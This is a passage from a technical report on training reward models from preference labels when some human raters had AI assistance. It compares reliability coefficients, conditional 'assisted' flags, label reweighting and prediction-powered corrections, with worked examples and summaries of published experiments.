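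Fixing the coefficient also determines the sign of the reward, because a reversed reward would predict the wrong choice for most unassisted raters. Most sources then don't have to be reliable, and assisted labels could outnumber unassisted ones four to one without reversing the scores. Hosseini and colleagues suggest anchoring the sign from outside as future work, so this version still needs to be tested. It also needs enough unassisted labels, on enough kinds of prompt, to determine the scores.

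The assisted coefficient must be able to rise above 1. The scaling in TriTrust-PBRL prevents this if the unassisted coefficient is to stay at 1. Suppose assisted raters choose the higher-scored response 95% of the time on comparisons where unassisted raters do so 88% of the time. The assisted coefficient is then log(0.95 / 0.05) / 2, or about 1.5.

A high coefficient for assisted raters may mean that the assistant helps them notice differences they would otherwise miss, or that it leads them all to copy suggestions that happen to agree with the scores. The coefficient rises in both cases because it measures how consistent the labels are with the shared scores. Labels with a higher coefficient also have more influence on those scores, so if raters are copying, the method gives the assistant's opinion extra weight, even with the unassisted coefficient fixed at 1.

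### Estimating reliability and label correctness in turn

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the flip model to text written by chatbots. They train the chatbot directly on preferences, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so there is no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the chatbot now makes it than the starting model did. The reliability estimates would work the same way with an ordinary reward model, although the reported gains might not carry over.

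Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, RE-PO alternates between two steps. Let p be the probability that the current scores give to the choice the rater made. The first step works out how likely it is that the label is correct:

w = qₖ p / [ qₖ p + (1 − qₖ)(1 − p) ]

Suppose the scores favour A by 2. If a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks A, w is 0.985. If the same rater picks B, w falls to 0.55, because the rater's high reliability roughly cancels the evidence from the scores. If a rater with a reliability of 0.6 picks B, w is only 0.17.

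The second step trains the chatbot on each label with weight w, and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. A label with a w of 0.17 therefore mostly trains the chatbot to prefer the response that the rater rejected. The second step also sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues start every rater's reliability at 0.9 and adjust it slightly after each small batch.

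MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, identifies its 227 annotators, so Cao and colleagues could estimate each one's reliability. They tested the trained chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a language model prefers a chatbot's answers to reference answers. The win rates below include the benchmark's correction for answer length.

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
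|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The gains were similar when a different language model did the judging. Most annotators received a reliability close to 1, but some received lower values, even when the starting value changed.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from telling annotators apart. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used data with no annotator names and treated all the labels as the work of one annotator, and the length-corrected rate still rose by as much as 7 points. Those gains must come from discounting individual labels. The MultiPref comparison includes only ordinary DPO and the full method. A third run with one reliability shared by all annotators would have separated the two effects. MultiPref also has no record of how reliable its annotators were.

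In a smaller experiment, Cao and colleagues knew the true reliabilities because they treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added a controlled amount of noise to copies of a dataset. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true values, even when one simulated annotator got steadily worse and the other did not. However, the noise was random, which is what the flip model assumes.

The researchers also prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to their true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. With real data, training is meant to find those probabilities, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Assisted labels make this a realistic risk, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the assistant may come from the same family. If both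 models make the same mistake, raters who copy it from the assistant will agree with the reward model's early predictions and be scored as highly reliable, while unassisted raters who notice the mistake will be scored as less reliable.

When pairs have several labels, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a related method that also adjusts training to how much the annotators agree. However, assisted raters may agree only because they saw the same AI output.

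### Why one number per source is not enough

A single coefficient can describe how noisy a source is relative to another, but not a difference in preference, such as a liking for longer answers. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. Unassisted raters split evenly, while 62% of assisted raters choose the longer one. If the reward model correctly gives the two responses equal scores, d is 0, and both the scaled model and the flip model predict 50% for assisted raters, whatever the values of the coefficient and q. The reward model can fit the assisted labels better only by giving longer responses higher scores, and both sources share those scores.

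A small calculation shows what training would do. Imagine that half the pairs are of this kind. In the other half, the lengths match but one response is better, and both groups choose it 80% of the time. Assisted raters supply 80% of the labels on each kind of pair, and the unassisted coefficient stays at 1. The best-fitting scaled model then makes these predictions:

| Choice | Unassisted: actual | Unassisted: predicted | Assisted: actual | Assisted: predicted |
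|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better response, lengths equal | 80% | 77% | 80% | 81% |
| The longer response, quality equal | 50% | 59% | 62% | 60% |

The longer response gets a bonus of about 0.36 that unassisted raters would not give it. The estimated coefficient for assisted raters is about 1.15, although they are no better at recognising quality. The model fits some of their preference for length as greater sensitivity to the scores, which raises the coefficient. As a result, the method gives more weight to each label from the biased source.

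*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* similarly criticizes methods for cleaning preference data because they often assume that noise is the same everywhere. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in tests on simulated robots, a leading noise-resistant method learned significantly worse in some settings where errors depended on features of the behaviour.

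### Varying the coefficient from label to label

One response to this limit is to give every label its own coefficient. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan do this in reliability-aware preference learning. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier form of this work as adjusting the coefficient for how difficult the comparison is, using signals such as the time a rater spent on it. Adjusting for difficulty alone would not solve the length problem, because it lowers the weight of every label on a hard pair, including those from raters who resisted the bias.

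Horter and colleagues therefore base the coefficient on what the rater chose. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring or the sunk cost fallacy. The coefficient for label i is then

αᵢ = σ( k (θ − Dᵢ) )

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply the coefficient falls around it. In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a coefficient of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. With these settings the formula works almost like a switch that discards any choice the judge finds suspicious.

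The researchers tested this method on about 29,000 questions written to provoke cognitive biases. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed coefficient of 1 gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time. With varying coefficients, it gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. Even when the simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with varying coefficients gave the sound answer 53.5% of the time.

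In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues compared ways of setting the coefficient. Basing it only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias gave 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% from a fixed coefficient. Basing it on the rater's choice gave 54.6%. The test had only 21 questions, but the gap is large, and it fits the argument that a correction must account for the direction of a bias.

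This answers the length problem only if the judge can tell when length was the reason for a choice. In these datasets, one answer was sound and the other was wrong in a known way, so spotting the biased choice was nearly the same task as answering the question. Ordinary preference pairs are harder to judge because a longer response is sometimes better. The improvement also closely tracked the judge's accuracy. The share of sound answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by no more than a point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The judge on the larger dataset also needed 20 checked examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse its verdict where it was systematically wrong.

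Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, this method can recover when the majority is wrong, because the judge supplies the missing information. However, the training data comes to resemble AI labels, since the labels that remain are largely those that match the judge's. If the judge and the raters' assistant come from the same model family, the judge may miss mistakes that raters copied from the assistant.

The method also isn't a valid probability model, because its coefficient depends on which response the rater chose. The probabilities of choosing A and B must add up to 1, but with a score difference of 2 and coefficients of 1 for choosing A and 0.05 for choosing B, they are 0.88 and 0.48, which add up to 1.36. The method is better understood as a way of weighting labels, and its scores no longer estimate how often any group of raters would prefer A.

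The assistance record contains less information, but the coefficient can legitimately use facts such as which display the rater used and whether the assistant gave a verdict, because these are fixed before the rater chooses. They can make the noise estimate more precise, but the model still predicts 50% for two responses with equal scores. To represent a preference for longer responses that only assisted raters have, the model must let the score itself differ between sources.

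## What happens when the reward model is told which labels were assisted?

If the reward model is given a training input recording whether a rater had AI assistance, it can learn to score responses differently for each group. Whoever later uses the model sets the same input to get the score that either group would give.

### A shared score and a second score

The simplest conditional model has two scores. Every label depends on a shared score r, and assisted labels also depend on a second score b, which captures the effect of assistance:

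log-odds of preferring A = [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] + a [ b(x, A) − b(x, B) ]

Here a is 1 for an assisted label and 0 for an unassisted one. Suppose again that 55% of unassisted raters and 70% of assisted raters prefer A. The shared difference is then 0.20 and the second difference is 0.65. The model fits both rates exactly, and changing the share of assisted labels no longer changes the scores.

The model can also represent the preference for length that a single coefficient could not. Suppose only assisted raters favour the longer of two equally good responses, and they choose it 62% of the time. The second score then gives the longer response a bonus of log(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49, and the shared score gives it none.

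The second score has to depend on the response. If assistance added the same amount to the scores of both responses being compared, the additions would cancel and could not be detected from the comparison.

Statisticians use the same equation to estimate treatment effects. *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2022) describes a model in which an outcome is a baseline plus an effect that applies only to treated cases. Search companies use a similar equation to predict clicks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study models that add a score for a document's relevance to a score for its position on the page. When a company ranks new results, it drops the position score, much as a developer would set *a* to 0.

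### Flags, heads and embeddings

A developer can give the network the label source in several ways. An *input flag* is a word placed before the prompt, or a 0 or 1 added to the numbers that the network has computed from the text. With *separate heads*, the network processes the text once, and two small final layers turn the result into an assisted score and an unassisted score. The two-score model is a version of this in which one head learns only the difference. A *learned embedding* is a list of numbers for each source, adjusted during training along with the rest of the network. It works almost the same way as a numerical flag when there are two sources, but has an advantage when there are dozens, because similar sources can end up with similar numbers.

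A limited search of research preprints in October 2026 found no reward model that takes rater assistance as an input. The search did not cover the wider web or companies' unpublished work, so such a model may exist. Liu and colleagues used the label source to choose the training and test labels for their reward model, but the model was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives human labels and AI labels separate preference probabilities, but its AI labels are produced without human involvement. The closest experiments condition on who the annotator was or what they were asked to judge, so they apply to assistance only by analogy.

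In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on three datasets. One has simulated users with directly opposed tastes, and another has simulated users who partly agree. The third has five human annotators' judgements of the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The table gives each design's accuracy in predicting individual users' choices after training on the largest training sets.

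| Design | Opposed simulated users | Partly agreeing simulated users | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |

When users had opposite preferences, the model with the ID in its prompt did no better than guessing, so it had in effect ignored the ID. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) warns that some algorithms can disregard a treatment indicator if they treat it like any other input. This can also happen in reward models because anything a flag for assisted labels adds to both responses' scores cancels, so the flag is useless until the network learns to combine it with features of the response. An ID also has no meaning for a language model before training,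 so a sentence saying that the rater saw a suggested answer might work better.

Training a separate model for each source ensures that the source is taken into account, but each model then learns from fewer labels. According to *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, separate models do well when the two groups have little in common and can do worse when the difference between them is simple. Assisted and unassisted raters probably agree on most pairs, which favours a shared model. The human annotators in the table also mostly agreed, each matching the majority on 81% to 87% of comparisons, and the best design beat pooling by only four points.

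Sharing a model across sources can reduce accuracy for whichever source is unusual. One of the partly agreeing simulated users sided with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, the model with the ID in its prompt with 36%, the embedding with 57% and the separate model with 71%. The embedding was the best design on average but still predicted this user's choices poorly. A developer who wants unassisted judgement from a dataset made up mostly of assisted labels should therefore check accuracy on unassisted labels separately.

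In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a general reward model and then continue training it on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for one domain, such as business or entertainment. A developer could likewise train on all the labels and finish with the unassisted ones, but a short second stage may leave much of the assisted raters' influence in place.

Some models are designed to discover groups of raters without any record of who belongs to which. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward functions for simulated robots and mixes them in proportions that depend on the movement being judged. The advantage over a single function was negligible with 10 annotators and larger with 100. But because the proportions depend only on the movements, the model must make the same prediction for assisted and unassisted raters who judge the same pair,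 so it cannot replace a record of which labels were assisted.

### What the "unassisted" setting estimates

When a is set to 0, the model estimates what share of raters would prefer A if they judged this pair without the assistant. If only assisted raters have judged pairs of that kind, nobody has observed that share, so the model has to infer it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which preference data can support "what if" questions like this one. Applied to assistance, the conditions are that the record is correct, that nothing unrecorded affects both who gets help and which response wins, and that every kind of response pair had some chance of going to each type of rater (overlap).

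Suppose a team provides the assistant only for pairs with one long and one short answer, because they take the most time to check. Assisted raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, and unassisted raters never see such a pair. All of these explanations fit:

| Bonus for length in the shared score | Bonus for length in the second score | Prediction with help | Prediction without help |
|---|---|---|---|
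| 0.49 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.49 | 62% | 50% |
| −0.50 | 0.99 | 62% | 38% |

People may already like long answers, the assistant may push them towards long answers, or it may overcome a dislike of them. More labels of the same kind would measure the 62% more precisely but wouldn't show which of these explanations is right.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how this affects a trained model. They used a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The two groups judged different kinds of prompt, so each objective appeared with only one prompt type. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often objective and prompt type matched. They trained each model on 30,000 labels and gave it the objective, either as a flag or through separate heads. The table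 gives accuracy on the mismatched pairs, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness.

| Training labels where prompt type matched objective | Flag | Two heads | Two heads with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

In the bottom row, every design performs close to chance. The same three models scored between 64% and 68% on matched pairs, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. The rows above show that a little overlap can help a lot, since mismatching one label in ten raised the last design's accuracy by more than five points.

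The adversary is an extra network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation of the text, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. This removes information about the prompt type that is unrelated to the preference. The method would be riskier with assisted labels. If long answers usually get assistance, the adversary pushes the main network to discard information about length, which raters may have good reasons to care about.

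### Breaking the link between items and help

The most direct remedy is to assign pairs to assisted or unassisted raters at random, and the split need not be equal. Suppose the team in the example collected 1,000 labels on its long-and-short pairs and sent a random fifth of the pairs to unassisted raters. With 800 assisted and 200 unassisted labels, the standard error of the assistance effect on length would be about 0.16, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.49 from zero.

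Without random assignment, a developer has to rely on whatever overlap the data happen to contain. Hager and colleagues prove that clicks cannot be used to separate relevance from position if each document only appears in one position. The two can be separated if the same document appears in different positions, which corresponds to doubly labelled pairs, or if similar documents appear in different positions and the relevance score changes smoothly with a document's features. In simulations with a million search sessions, a model that computed relevance from features recovered the position effects without any reshuffling, while a model with a separate number for each document needed some.

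Reward models need more overlap between label sources than the basic search model needs between positions. In the search model, a position has the same effect on every document, so a few documents shown in more than one position can be enough to estimate it. The effect of assistance, however, varies with the response. Cooking questions labelled by both assisted and unassisted raters provide little evidence of how an assistant changes people's judgement of code, so each kind of response pair needs some labels from both sources.

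Overlap may also not be enough if the model lacks information that determined the assignment. Hager and colleagues simulated this by hiding 36 of the 136 document features that decided the ranking. The estimates of position effects were wrong, and they got worse as the ranking became less random. If a manager uses a difficulty rating to decide which pairs go to assisted raters, the reward model's developer needs that rating too.

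Where labels are sparse, a penalty can keep the second score small. Adding a term such as λ times the average of b² to the training loss makes the model use the second score only when the labels justify it. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) recommends controlling the size of a treatment effect separately from the baseline, which pulls poorly measured effects towards one common value. Here that common value is equivalent to no effect, because an effect that is the same for both responses cancels when they are compared. *Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival* (2026) similarly models patients from two data sources with a shared baseline and a deviation that is zero unless the data support a difference.

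When the labels fit several explanations equally well, the penalty determines which one the model learns. In the example with no overlap, penalising only the second score selects the first row of the table and predicts that 62% of unassisted raters would choose the longer answer. Penalising both scores equally splits the bonus in half and predicts 56%. The evidence doesn't favour either prediction. For such pairs, the score reported as "unassisted" is mostly the assisted score, so users should know which pairs these are.

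Penalising the shared score too heavily causes the opposite mistake, because the second score then includes preferences that both groups hold. *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* addresses this by giving the baseline the estimated probability that a case received the treatment as an extra input. A reward model could use the probability of assistance in the same way if the developer can calculate it from the prompt alone, since a new response has no second response to compare it with.

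### When the flag stands for the people

The learned effect of the assistant may also include differences between raters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more negative view of AI changed AI-generated labels more often than people with a favourable view. They changed more labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. If a project lets raters choose whether to use the assistant, those who favour AI will probably supply most of the assisted labels. The second score will then include their habits, and setting a to 0 will remove those habits along with the effect of the assistant.

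It is better to have every rater label some pairs with the assistant and others without it, chosen at random. The developer can then add a small adjustment for each rater and estimate the effect of assistance from differences within the same person's work. However, raters who have used an assistant for weeks may keep applying its criteria when they work alone.

### How detailed the record should be

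The version of the assistant can matter, as well as how its suggestions are displayed. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts labelled passages of text by the kind of reasoning they contained. Experts who received suggestions agreed with one another less when each had a personalised suggestion model than when they all used the same one. The two kinds of model were used in different phases of the project, so something else may have contributed to the difference. A flag that marked labels only as "assisted" would not have recorded which kind of model was used.

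Recording more detail about how each label was made leaves fewer labels for each combination of conditions. Five forms of help, three assistant versions and two levels of rater experience make 30 combinations. With 3,000 assisted labels on one kind of pair, the log-odds of a preference have a standard error of about 0.04 if the labels are pooled, and about 0.20 if they are divided equally among the combinations. Hager and colleagues also get 30 combinations, from five positions, three content types and two devices, and point out that overlap has to connect all of them.

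Adding effects together is more economical than giving each combination its own:

b = b(any help) + b(form of help) + b(assistant version) + b(rater experience)

This approach needs one common effect and ten deviations, and a penalty can hold each deviation near zero. The estimate for a new assistant version then starts at the average effect for its form of help and moves away from it as labels arrive. Using so few effects assumes, for example, that a new version changes judgements by about the same amount in every display. That assumption fails if a version has better evidence but worse verdicts, and the developer should then add a separate effect for that combination of version and display.

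If the record includes the rater's answers before and after help, the model can use both, with the assistance indicator a set to 0 for the first and 1 for the second. This comparison is precise because the rater and the pair stay the same. Suppose 200 raters answer twice, and 24 switch to the longer response while 4 switch away from it. The net shift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5. Two separate groups of 200 would give a standard error of about 5. But people may stick to an answer they have already given, so the model should treat help after an initial answer as a separate form of assistance.

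### Changing only the flag

A developer can check what the model has learned from the flag by scoring the same pair twice, changing only the flag. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) describes estimating an effect from a single model this way, by predicting the outcome with the treatment set to 1, predicting it again with the treatment set to 0, and subtracting. The developer can then compare the predicted shift with the actual difference between assisted and unassisted raters on doubly labelled pairs held out of training.

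The order of the responses is random, so the average shift towards "response A" will be about zero even if assistance has a strong effect. The developer should instead count choices of the response that the model predicts assistance will favour. That count cannot show whether the model has ignored the flag, so a second count should track choices of the response that the assistant suggested, or of the longer response.

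If assisted raters choose the suggested response 12 points more often than unassisted raters but the reward model predicts no difference, the model is not using the flag that marks assisted labels. Separate heads or a weaker penalty may help. If the model predicts a 12-point difference and the real one is 2 points, its estimate of the assistant's effect probably includes a difference between items or raters.

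The doubly labelled pairs should include the kinds that normally go to only one type of rater, since the model is most likely to be wrong on those. The developer also has to assign raters to the assisted and unassisted groups at random. If enthusiasts make up the assisted group in both the training data and the test, the predicted and observed shifts will agree even though both misstate the assistant's effect.

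With one label of each type on 400 pairs, the observed shift has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a shift of 12 points but not one of 3. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 pairs, so most projects can test the flag on a few broad kinds of prompt and will have to trust the model on the rest.

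## How can assisted labels be reweighted or corrected towards unassisted judgement?

A developer who only wants to predict unassisted raters' preferences can use an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, rather than one that predicts both groups, if the assisted labels can be adjusted to stand in for unassisted ones. The adjustment suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, where it would also undo whatever the assistant got right.

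There are three ways to adjust assisted labels, each for a different problem. A source weight makes every assisted label count for less. Importance weights compensate when assisted raters judged a different mix of pairs than unassisted raters did. A residual correction measures how much the two groups' answers differ on the same pairs and subtracts the difference. Researchers have tested these methods on labels from AI systems, bots and crowdworkers, so the results apply to assisted raters only by analogy.

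### One weight for each source

A weight multiplies a label's contribution to the training loss. Suppose assisted labels get a weight of w and unassisted labels keep a weight of 1. If f is the share of labels that are assisted, the reward model fits the preference rate

p_U + s (p_A − p_U),  where s = w f / (w f + 1 − f)

Here p_U and p_A are the unassisted and assisted rates, and s is the assisted labels' share of the total weight. Lowering w lowers s, but s stays above 0 as long as w does, so some of the gap always remains. In the earlier pooling example, 55% of unassisted raters and 70% of assisted raters preferred response A, and 80% of the labels were assisted:

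| Weight on assisted labels | Fitted preference for A | Bias left | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 12.0 points | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 10.0 points | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 7.5 points | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 4.3 points | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 55.6% | 0.6 points | 0.22 |
| 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 0.20 |

Halving the weight of assisted labels removes only 2 of the 12 points they add to the fitted rate, because there are four assisted labels for every unassisted one. If all the labels on some kind of pair are assisted, their share of the total weight, s, is 1 for any positive weight, and the fitted rate stays at 70%.

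A small weight can still be better than none, because the assisted labels reduce random error. Take one kind of pair with n assisted labels and preferences not far from even. The weight that gives the lowest expected squared error is about

w = 1 / (1 + 4nδ²)

where δ is the gap between the two rates. With 800 assisted labels, the best weight is 0.014 for a gap of 15 points and 0.44 for a gap of 2 points. The combined weight of all the assisted labels, nw, can never exceed 1/(4δ²). For a gap of 15 points, that is the weight of 11 unassisted labels, no matter how many assisted labels the developer buys. For a gap of 2 points it is the weight of 625. Choosing the weight also requires an estimate of δ, and a developer who has a good one could subtract the gap instead.

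### Weights for the mix of pairs

The importance weight for a type of pair is the share the developer wants that type to have, divided by its share in the data. Suppose 60% of the assisted pairs are about code and 40% are casual chat, but the developer wants to match the chatbot's users, who send 30% code and 70% chat. Code pairs then get a weight of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and chat pairs get 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75.

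If assisted raters choose the longer response on 80% of code pairs and 55% of chat pairs, the topic weights change their overall rate from 70% to 62.5%. This drop comes only from the new mix of code and chat pairs, so it isn't a correction towards unassisted judgement. If unassisted raters would choose the longer response on 70% of code pairs and 50% of chat pairs, their rate for the reweighted mix is 56%. The remaining 6.5-point gap exists because the two groups answer differently on the same pairs, and topic weights can't remove it.

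Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 10,000 weighted labels give an estimate about as precise as 7,300 equally weighted ones would.

### Weights learned from a trusted set

A developer can also leave the choice of weights to an algorithm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DORM*, start with weights based on how uncertain and inconsistent a model's predictions are, then refine them to improve the reward model's performance on validation data. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start every label at a weight of 1 and repeat four steps:

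1. Train the reward model for a while, multiplying each label's loss by its weight.
2. Measure the model's loss on a small set of trusted labels.
3. Differentiate through the training in step 1 to find how the trusted loss would have changed if each label had counted slightly more.
4. Lower the weight of labels that would have raised the trusted loss, and raise the weight of those that would have lowered it.

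In symbols, the last step is

wᵢ ← max( 0, wᵢ − η ∂L_trusted / ∂wᵢ )

where η sets the size of the change. The derivative is a metagradient, a slope that takes account of the training process itself. The method builds on *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an efficient way to compute such slopes. Driss and colleagues usually train for about a tenth of a full run between updates. At the end of each run they reset the reward model but keep the weights. Updating after nearly every training step would be cheaper per update, but it made the results significantly worse.

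For example, suppose a reward model has a single parameter b, the bonus it gives to longer responses. Assisted raters chose the longer response 70% of the time, and trusted raters chose it 60% of the time. After ordinary training on the assisted labels, the model predicts 70%, so b is too high for the trusted set. Giving more weight to labels that favour the longer response would raise b further, so step 4 lowers their weight and raises the weight of labels that favour the shorter one. The model's prediction matches the trusted raters' 60% when each label for the longer response has about 64% of the weight of a label for the shorter one.

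These weights can therefore change the answer, which a source weight cannot do when all the labels are assisted. But they can only rebalance answers that raters gave. If every assisted rater chose the longer response, no set of positive weights would produce a rate of 60%.

Driss and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare replies from different chatbots. They had 155,577 human labels and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the same pairs. Gemini's choice matched the human one 68% of the time. The trusted set was 3,000 Arena comparisons on expert-level prompts, with another 547 for testing.

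The most relevant experiment compared reward models trained on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both together. Without weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, the Gemini labels alone did poorly, and the mixture fell in between. With weights, the Gemini labels came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture gave the best result. The paper plots these losses without printing their values, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test set is also small, with 547 pairs, and even a simple accuracy figure on it would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

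The weighted models had an advantage because they learned from 3,000 trusted labels that the unweighted models never used. A fairer test would add those labels to the unweighted models' training data. Driss and colleagues did this for a different target, a set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons labelled by qualified annotators or checked against known answers. Using 250 of these pairs to set weights and training directly on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them, at every budget they tried. At least in that setting, the 250 pairs were more useful for setting weights than as extra training data.

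Weighting 155,577 ordinary Arena labels also produced a large gain on this target, lowering the test loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Assigning every response the same score would give 0.693. In another test, the researchers mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The weights on these labels fell during training, although the method did not use the flags.

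Independent tests would be useful because the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Three of the seven list Hiddenweights, a company looking for early customers, as an affiliation. Hiddenweights names one of the three, Andrew Ilyas, as its co-founder and chief scientist. The other four list Arena, which supplied the human labels. The remaining affiliations are UCLA, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

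To apply the method to assisted labels, a developer would use unassisted labels as the trusted set. One weight per label is a lot to learn from a few thousand trusted labels, so Driss and colleagues also tried computing the weight from the text of the prompt and responses:

wᵢ = log( 1 + exp( a·φᵢ + c ) )

Here φᵢ is a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the text, and the method learns the coefficients a and the constant c. The formula gave results similar to those from individual weights. It also worked on new labels and on reward models up to 14 times larger than the one used to learn it, so a developer would not have to repeat the computationally demanding step for each new model. φᵢ could also include the form of help and the assistant's version, although nobody has tested this.

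Keeping only the most useful labels is a riskier alternative. Driss and colleagues used TracIn, which estimates each label's influence on the trusted loss, to select the top 10%. The shorter response won in 81% of these labels, compared with 40% in the full pool, and the test loss rose to 1.739. The researchers do not claim that length caused the higher loss, but a developer trying to remove an assistant's bias towards long answers could end up with a bias towards short ones.

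They also prove a result that supports weighting in principle. In a simplified regression problem where half the labels have a small systematic error, adding more labels does not remove the error, but using as few as four trusted examples to select labels removes it as the data grows. The proof assumes that a large unbiased group of labels exists and that the algorithm can search every possible selection of a given size. No such group would exist if an assistant shifted raters' judgement a little on every pair.

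### Subtracting the gap

Suppose assisted raters have judged 10,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and chosen the longer one 70% of the time. The developer draws another 500 pairs from the same source and has each judged by one assisted and one unassisted rater:

| | Unassisted rater chose longer | Unassisted rater chose shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted rater chose longer | 280 | 60 | 340 |
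| Assisted rater chose shorter | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

On these pairs, assisted raters chose the longer response 68% of the time and unassisted raters 60% of the time. The two raters disagreed on 80 pairs, or 16%. The corrected estimate adds the difference between the groups to the rate from the large sample:

70% + (60% − 68%) = 62%

The result is higher than the unassisted raters' 60% because the 500 pairs seem to have been slightly less favourable to long responses than the 10,000. Assisted raters chose the longer response 2 percentage points less often on the 500 pairs than on the 10,000, and the correction assumes that unassisted raters would have shown the same difference.

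To find the standard error, score each doubly labelled pair as the unassisted choice minus the assisted one, counting the longer response as 1 and the shorter as 0. The result is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The standard error of the corrected rate is then

√( 0.154 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 ) ≈ 1.8 points

The 500 unassisted labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500), or about 2.2 points. Reaching 1.8 points without assisted labels would take about 730 unassisted ones.

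Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Here the assisted labels serve as the predictions. According to the same paper, most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes that preferences already seen do not affect which items are labelled next. A developer who keeps sending pairs for a second label because the early results looked odd would need a version that does not rely on this assumption.

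The saving depends on having both labels for the same pairs. If unassisted raters had judged 500 pairs and assisted raters 10,000 different ones, with rates of 60% and 70% respectively, the estimated gap would be 10 points. Subtracting that gap from 70% would return the unassisted 60%, so the assisted labels would contribute nothing to the estimate.

Buying both labels for new pairs is also poor value if the developer wants only this one rate. It takes 1,000 labels, and 1,000 unassisted labels would give a standard error of only 1.5 points. It is better to add an unassisted label to 500 of the original 10,000 pairs, chosen at random, which costs half as much and still gives a standard error of about 1.8 points.

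The correction becomes less useful as disagreement rises. If the two groups' rates stayed the same but the raters disagreed on more than about 24% of pairs, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the unassisted labels alone. Disagreement can easily be that high in preference data. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons without AI assistance. At that level, the standard error would be 2.3 points with the correction and 2.2 without it.

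A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adjusting how much the predictions contribute. In the example, the estimate becomes

60% + λ (70% − 68%)

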